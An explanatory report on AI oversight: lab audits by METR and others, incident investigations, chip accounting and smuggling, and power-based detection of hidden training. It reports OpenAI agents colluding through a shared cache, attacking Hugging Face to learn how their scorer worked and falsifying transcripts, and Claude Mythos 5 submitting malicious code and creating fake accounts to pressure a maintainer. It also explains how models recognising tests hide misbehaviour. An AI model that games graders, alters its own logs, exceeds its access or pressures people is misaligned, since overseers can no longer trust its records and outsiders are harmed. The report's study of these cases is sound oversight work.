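Outsiders could not use Anthropic's system card to check the company's claim that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. METR could check the claim because it had seen Anthropic's internal evidence.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

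METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but it gave readers less reason for concern than the underlying evidence did.

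METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.

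The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

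METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If overall progress doubled, a simple calculation puts the speed-up from AI alone at 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8. If overall progress instead sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, the speed-up from AI alone would be roughly 1.2 to 2.6. The threshold of two is inside that range, so even extensive access did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

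Readers cannot check METR's reasoning very well either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR began this work in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, but the redactions show how much a lab can remove even without a veto.

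A committee of the British parliament asked for the redacted material in November. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders therefore have to trust METR rather than Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has less reason to understate the risk, but a foreign government would probably want more than METR's assurance.

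### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data proving it had broken in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some attacked Hugging Face instead.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI then invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a more complicated account.

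Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that other agents were downloading software from the same internal store, and they began leaving messages there by creating folders in its cache. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, so hundreds of them looked for a general way to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript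 check the agents were trying to defeat.

A lab can store answers more securely if agents are breaking in to steal them. But if agents are trying to deceive whoever grades them, as METR's account suggests, the lab and any auditor also have to worry about whether the lab's records are accurate. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had succeeded, on a small scale, in making parts of the transcript show a different command from the one they ran.

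The investigators from METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI at every stage. OpenAI set the period and the questions. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the affair. The investigators spent six days on site instead of the planned two. After their first two reports raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back and gave them a fuller set. They didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name.

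OpenAI was helpful by the standards of such investigations. It shared more than a thousand complete transcripts, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those described in the text. But OpenAI limited the public report to thirty quotations of raw reasoning, while METR's private report had contained more than a hundred. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Air-crash investigators don't have this concern because they don't need an airline's permission to investigate.

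### The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

Another test went wrong in July 2026, this time one run by an outside body, the UK AI Security Institute. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

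Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was frank about this, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute replayed the scenario for its own analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when the institute asked it separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often said yes. An evaluation that only asked the model about right and wrong would have been falsely reassuring.

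Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. Some of the drop in attacks may therefore have come from recognising the test.

The institute added a realistic test that Anthropic had not run in its own assessment, and a replay that separated the model's statements from its actions. Both depended on Anthropic's cooperation, because ordinary customers do not get Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. The institute was also investigating a failure of its own test environment, so that part of its analysis was a self-report, with Anthropic as the outsider. This is a good reason for both sides to publish.

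### Who pays, and who chooses

METR took no fee for either investigation and, according to its page About METR, is funded by donations. It does accept free computing from the labs, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face case. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing.

Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic pays the firm directly, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to be financially independent of the company they evaluate, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets them. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Goodfire's independence is also open to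 question. Mowshowitz thinks its agreement with OpenAI looks like contract work, but notes a report that Goodfire turned down an OpenAI takeover worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that money is not its main motive.

An auditor that takes no fee from a lab can still have other ties to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

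The point about authority is right, and only a law could deal with it. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack and said publicly that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold the company said it had not. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please the labs would probably have done neither. But the labs chose METR, and a lab with something to hide might choose someone else. The European Commission avoids this problem because it can appoint its own experts.

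### Too few auditors

Six people cannot follow everything that happens at a company the size of Anthropic. External audits also tend to involve the same few organisations. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR overlooks a problem, the labs and regulators may all overlook it too.

AI can do some of the work of an audit. The three investigators at OpenAI had six days on site and roughly 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. Reading them all themselves would have meant about 72 per person per day. Instead, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents will probably become more reliable, but an auditor who uses a lab's model to examine that lab's models needs some way to check the results.

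Standards would help new auditors enter the field. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter, as does access. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for describing the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it. But Stanciuc notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

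Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready for auditors. Companies do not usually make structured claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, points out that most tests of how well models work by themselves had become too easy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that its model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Auditors can identify weak evidence like this, but they cannot always supply better evidence.

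Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to deal with this by having the developer state specific safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or disprove. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, whether tough tests can provoke them into it, whether they have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are much harder to verify than a count of chips, but unlike a general statement about "alignment", they are specific enough that Apollo could be proved wrong.

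### Models that recognise a test

An auditor usually wants to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. But a model may detect unrealistic details in a test, such as a company with no history or a password left in an obvious place, and behave better than it otherwise would. Developers call this evaluation awareness.

The effect on the results can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks that it takes to be real, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The auditor will then see misbehaviour in only

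(1 − 0.8) × 10% = 2%

of the tests. If the auditor can read the model's raw reasoning and discard every test that it recognised, the remaining tests will show the true 10%. This works only if the model writes down its suspicions. A developer that trains a model not to mention them could make the results look better without improving its behaviour.

A better approach is to examine what the model did in ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test. Auditors need access to records of internal use to do this, which is one of the strongest arguments for embedding evaluators. Apollo will look at such records at OpenAI. But the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case show that auditors also need logs the model cannot alter.

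### Runs that nobody shows the auditor

OpenAI has agreed to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run. METR can check a great deal about that run, but it has to take OpenAI's word that there is no larger one. Similarly, the Hugging Face investigation covered only one of the many incidents that California's complaint alleges.

Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing for themselves which runs to examine. Suppose a lab lists 200 training runs, of which five broke the rules. An auditor who examines 74 runs chosen at random has a 90% chance of including at least one of the five, by the IAEA's sampling formula. But if the lab left those five off the list, the auditor could examine every run on it and find no violations.

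An auditor who works inside the lab is more likely to notice that a run has been left off the list, since colleagues talk about their projects and internal documents mention them. Even so, METR reviewers have had to accept many of a lab's answers on good faith, and they doubt that their methods would work against a developer determined to mislead them. To show that a list of runs is complete, an auditor would have to match it against all the computation the lab's chips performed, which requires technical checks in the data centre.

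The Decoder reports that METR also wants labs to log every case of serious misbehaviour by their agents and open the worst cases to deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers. A compulsory log would give auditors a list to sample from. Leaving a case out would also be a specific breach that an employee could report.

### Self-report and audit side by side

External audits rely partly on what labs disclose. Anthropic's risk report gave METR a claim to test, and METR learned of the falsified transcripts only because OpenAI had kept records and handed them over. A lab that must publish detailed claims and let someone else choose which ones to examine will find it much harder to deceive than a lab that does only one of these. For now, labs still control most of the choice over what gets examined.

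| | Self-report | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since the lab's staff already have the data | Higher: about half a person-year for METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, and $400,000 of computing for the Hugging Face investigation |
| Speed | Days to weeks, if the lab wants to be quick | About six weeks from the Hugging Face attack to METR's report, and eleven weeks of work at Anthropic |
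| Coverage | Potentially everything the lab does, but only what it notices and chooses to mention | In depth, but only the models, runs and dates that the lab opens up |
| Independence | None | Partial, while labs choose the auditors, supply their computing and can withdraw access |
| Typical failure | The lab leaves out or softens bad news, or never notices it | The auditor draws a sound conclusion from incomplete records, or cannot publish the evidence for it |

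## Counting AI chips and finding the ones that are missing

An auditor can check a lab's list of training runs against the work its chips did, but only if someone knows where all the chips are. A government checking another country has the same problem on a larger scale. The usual proposal is chip accounting, which means recording every AI chip as it leaves the factory, tracking it from owner to owner, and counting how many are missing.

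Nuclear inspectors already keep accounts like this for uranium and plutonium. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because they are separate items that can carry serial numbers, while some plutonium always sticks to the inside of the pipes.

### From the factory to the server rack

The count begins at the factories because so few of them make AI chips. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, notes that TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors would record how many chips those plants produce.

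A plant might understate its output, so inspectors need a second figure to check it against. They can use memory sales, since each model of AI chip needs a known amount of memory. If memory makers sold enough for 10 million chips and the plants reported making 9 million, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a rough public version of this check, which estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the four leading chip designers use.

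When a chip is sold, the chipmaker records its serial number and buyer, the buyer registers as the owner, and any resale goes into the same register. The owner also declares where the chips are, and inspectors visit to check. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner has registered 100,000 chips at a site but secretly sold 1,000 of them, the IAEA's sampling formula gives an inspector who looks for 230 randomly chosen serial numbers a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

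Finally, the verifier adds everything up:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips confirmed destroyed − chips confirmed on site

The result is the maximum number of chips an undeclared project could hold, provided the production figure is complete. Chips from an unknown factory would be missing from that figure, so the result would be too low.

According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 onwards, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites came to only about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. These may have gone to China or been in a warehouse, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but they still have to find the chips.

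### How many chips there are, and who owns them

No public register of this kind exists, so worldwide figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimates on chipmakers' revenue, analysts' reports and news of large purchases. It converts every chip to "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of Nvidia's H100. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

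In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's later figures imply about 22 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 50 million by early December 2026, though this extrapolation could easily be off by several million.

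Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned more than 70%. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent the rest, mostly from these same companies, so a register of owners would barely cover two of the labs that governments most want to check. The register would also have to record who rents large numbers of chips.

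The uncertainty in these chip counts is large enough to matter. Epoch AI's range for Google's own TPU chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. In April 2026, according to its changelog, Epoch found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the world total by around 1 million, or 5%. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 chips, so an error that size could hide 34 such runs. Timing adds more uncertainty, because chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and the chips may take weeks or months to start work in a data centre.

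Epoch set out to describe the market, not to catch cheats, and its revenue-based estimates cannot detect a missing 1% or 2% of chips. They are even weaker for China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the public count of Chinese AI systems as a lower bound, partly because so little information is public.

### Chips smuggled into China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling that evades these restrictions offers the best evidence of how well anyone can currently track a chip after it is sold.

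Epoch AI used two approaches to estimate how many AI chips smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

One calculation starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents from the legal supply chain. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The increase is mostly guesswork. If investigators catch 80% of smuggling, the true total is 1.25 times what they found, but if they catch 10%, it is ten times what they found. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median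 estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other calculation starts with vendors in the Chinese grey market, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplies their likely number, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000.

The closeness of the two medians is only somewhat reassuring, because the calculations share some cases and both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. Two companies, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, so the evidence depends heavily on what happened to their chips.

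Earlier estimates were lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS model to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 100,000 | 13,000 to 600,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 380,000 | 450,000 | 190,000 to 1.3 million |
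| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 470,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Most of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates comes from the kinds of chip in each. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

The prosecutions give some idea of how the trade works. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. The indictment, as Epoch quotes it, alleges that the servers went to a company that "did not have the capacity to store or use" them, and that brokers then sent most of them on to China. The indictment traces only about $510 million worth of servers to China. If the allegation about the company's capacity is right, a single visit to its premises would have raised serious questions.

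In a much smaller Florida case, prosecutors described a fake property company in Tampa that sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CyberScoop contrasts his denial with charges of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia has the best sales records, but it also profits from the sales, so a verifier would want access to the records without having to rely on the company's interpretation of them.

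### What China makes and buys openly

By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips make up less than half of China's supply. Its figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. About 220,000 of these were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules.

Huawei has become China's leading source of AI compute, according to Epoch, though its chips are still some way behind Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China for the US Congress, attributes the gap in chip quality to weak Chinese manufacturing equipment. But it found that China remains the biggest market for chipmaking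 equipment despite the restrictions, and that poor checks after a sale let Chinese factories keep restricted tools.

Huawei's chips also show how a factory count can mislead. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* repeats the common belief that TSMC's factories in Taiwan made the Ascend 910C for Huawei illicitly. If so, TSMC could have counted every chip correctly but recorded the wrong customer.

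Legal sales could soon matter more than either. The same article cites a CNAS estimate that the current US export rule would allow sales of up to 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips to China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this would exceed the median estimate for all the smuggling through 2025. The legal sales would at least be documented. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers in January 2026 to check who their customers are, certify the physical security of the sites and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance.

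### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors can visit a site only now and then, and a truck can empty it the next day. Location verification would let them check more often. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only this chip holds and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

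distance ≤ signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply over fibre 4 milliseconds after contacting a chip, the chip is within 400 km. Even with a straight-line radio link at the speed of light, the chip could be at most 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

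The method is attractive because a smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because the network may just be busy. The method is also too imprecise to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device that stays in Singapore.

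The simplest way to evade it is to unplug the chip from the internet. The register would then show that the chip had stopped responding, and the authorities could ask the owner to produce it. That is much better than first learning of a missing chip through an indictment a year later, but the chip might already be in use in China.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement, according to Legis1. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. The bill had not become law by mid-July, but it was expected to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*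 (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks' office.

In a version of the text published by the House Rules Committee (2025), the requirement applies before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner, or one that never leaves the United States.

Supporters see location checks as a way to sell more chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without them officials must choose between broad export bans, which push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and approving sales that smugglers can divert. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own software to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to Nvidia's servers. Installation would be optional, so the software could help an honest data centre show where its chips are, but it wouldn't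 catch smugglers, because they wouldn't install it.

In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

### What a gap of 1.5% could hide

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for an agreement based on chip accounting. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

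*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary by another outlet, puts the share of chips under tracking at 98.5%. The project itself estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides do their jobs competently. A reader quotes this estimate in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The 1.5% of chips left untracked in the summary's figure is close to the pessimistic end of the project's range.

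The table applies a 1.5% gap to three sizes of the world's stock of AI chips. The last is the stock at the end of 2028, just before the deal in the scenario, if it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Untracked at 1.5% | Runs of 10^26 FLOP they could do at once, in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 300,000 | 10 |
| 50 million (about December 2026) | 750,000 | 26 |
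| 390 million (end of 2028) | 5.9 million | 200 |

An owner could also pool the chips. In 100 days, 750,000 of them could complete one run of about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If they were H100s, they would need more than a gigawatt of power, so they would be hard to hide at one site but easier to hide across 26 smaller ones.

The project's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be only 0.4% of the stock at the end of 2028, but it is enough for about 50 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Someone replying in the same discussion pointed out that this estimate covers chips diverted before anyone starts looking for them, so fewer should stay hidden.

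The evidence is mixed on whether 98.5% is realistic. Epoch's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's compute leaked to one country under the export controls. Plan A's factories and buyers would be supervised much more closely, and China would help with the count, at least officially. But the smugglers in the known cases were mostly businesses trying to make money, and a government preparing a secret project would probably be more careful.

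An agreement would also have to deal with the several hundred thousand chips already smuggled into China. China can't declare them without admitting that its companies evaded US law, and any it leaves out would be missing from the count from the start. The obvious remedy is an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, though it would be hard to win support for one in Washington.

### How long the count stays useful

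Chips sold before the register opened leave a gap in it, but their share of the world's compute shrinks as new chips are added. The stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, so chips more than two years old make up about 15% of the world's compute, and those more than three years old about 6%. The longer governments wait to start the register, the more old chips they have to trace.

A register of AI chips has to record their computing power as well as their number, because each missing chip matters more as chips get faster. Epoch estimates that the average smuggled chip had the computing power of 0.9 H100s in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, so the same number of chips provided nearly twice as much computing power.

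New manufacturers are a bigger problem for the method because they can make the production total wrong. If China signed an agreement, inspectors could count chips at its factories as they would at TSMC's. Otherwise, they would have to estimate production from China's stock of chipmaking machines, which is much less precise.

Ordinary computers also provide compute outside the register. Astral Codex Ten relays Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to enlist in secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice today's level, Plan A would cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom.

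Better algorithms weaken chip counting the most. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in two years matching today's frontier would take about 1% or less of the world's phones and computers. Missing AI chips would also become more useful. A gap of 1.5% grows 2.6-fold a year along with the total stock, and each missing chip can do three times as much each year, so the number of today's frontier models that someone could secretly train rises almost eightfold a year.

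Plan A tries to avoid this by holding back algorithms and letting capabilities grow mainly through more chips. Algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't, according to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The post also describes Tom Davidson's objection that this approach builds a growing pile of "dry tinder", because the counted chips would be available for a race if the deal collapsed.

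The summary of Plan A estimates that developing the verification technology would take one to two years, and that it would take about ten years for anyone to assemble enough untrackable compute to matter. Ten years seems plausible if governments can slow the spread of better algorithms. If they can't, a few hundred H100s could do four years from now what takes 29,000 today. Smugglers have already moved far more than a few hundred chips in a single case.

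## Checking what runs inside a declared data centre

Inspectors who have counted every chip at a data centre still don't know what the chips are computing. Suppose a site has 100,000 registered H100s, and the owner claims to use them only to answer customers' questions. The inspectors can't check this directly, because the model weights, the code and the customers' conversations are secret. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29% of the site's capacity for 100 days, so the owner could run it and still serve many customers.

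### Six layers

Baker and colleagues, in their July 2025 paper on verifying international agreements, sort the possible checks into six layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep records of their own work | The verifier may not trust the chips' makers, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
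| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Some technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | It depends how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

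A complete verification scheme has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that the models and data have the required properties, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues designed each layer to cover all four. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so perfect checks on the declared work achieve little if nobody looks for undeclared work.

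One layer can catch what another misses. A power meter might show that the chips did more work than the owner's records account for, and a technician might reveal that someone had bypassed the meter. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. The real figure would be lower because a state that controlled the guards could interfere with the meters and the taps at the same time, although Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent".

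The three layers that rely on people could start with fairly little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet.

### Guards, seals and inspections

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checks between rival states, proposes physical security measures in which guards or cameras continuously record who enters a data centre and which machines they touch. The verifier would also watch the cabling and install sensors to detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out of the building. Inspectors would periodically examine a random sample of the equipment and any seals on it.

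A seal can show that someone has opened a server since the last visit, provided nobody can forge it. The draft does not rely on seals alone against a highly capable state. It also treats any chip made by the other side as untrustworthy, even after inspection, because inspectors could miss a malicious circuit among billions of transistors.

Guards and seals are available now. They can show that the equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it, but not what it computed. The other checks depend on them, since a meter on the main power cable is no use if the building has an undisclosed second cable.

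### Telling training from inference by power use

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, which uses less power than calculating. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Power use during inference is more irregular because customers' requests arrive at random.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the owner's control could detect this rhythm. The meter needs only two readings a second. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

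They then tried eight ways of disguising the training, and only one defeated the method. In its strongest form, that disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

In small-scale training, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If the same increase applied at the frontier, a hidden run that would normally need 29,000 chips would need between 56,000 and 106,000. The owner of our 100,000-chip site would have to divert at least half of its chips to the run, and customers would probably notice.

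The results are promising for such a cheap instrument, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre's power supply. It can also raise a false alarm over any other job with a similar rhythm, and it only detects training in which the chips work in step.

Measurements closer to the chips give more detail. Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip. Kimpson and colleagues note that accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest cases when the training was disguised. The readings also pass through software that the owner controls, so a dishonest owner might falsify them.

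### Recognising the declared work

Methods that learn to recognise training can miss it when it is disguised in a way they haven't seen. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a detector that learns only what the permitted work looks like and flags anything else.

Kimpson clamped a probe around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours at almost 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson trained a detector on recordings of the chip answering prompts and sitting idle. The detector checked the test recordings in five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches looked abnormal.

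The test recordings contained 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, some only about five seconds long. The detector caught all of them, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At a rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours per detector, a site with a detector on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore alarms unless many detectors went off together. This might work for frontier training, which uses thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip. That chip ran inference for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest, so the false-alarm rate at a busy site could be much higher.

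The detector's accuracy also depends on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, a fault that is easy to notice. It was worse when some training got into the recordings, because the detector then missed hidden training and raised no alarms on the permitted work that would have revealed the fault.

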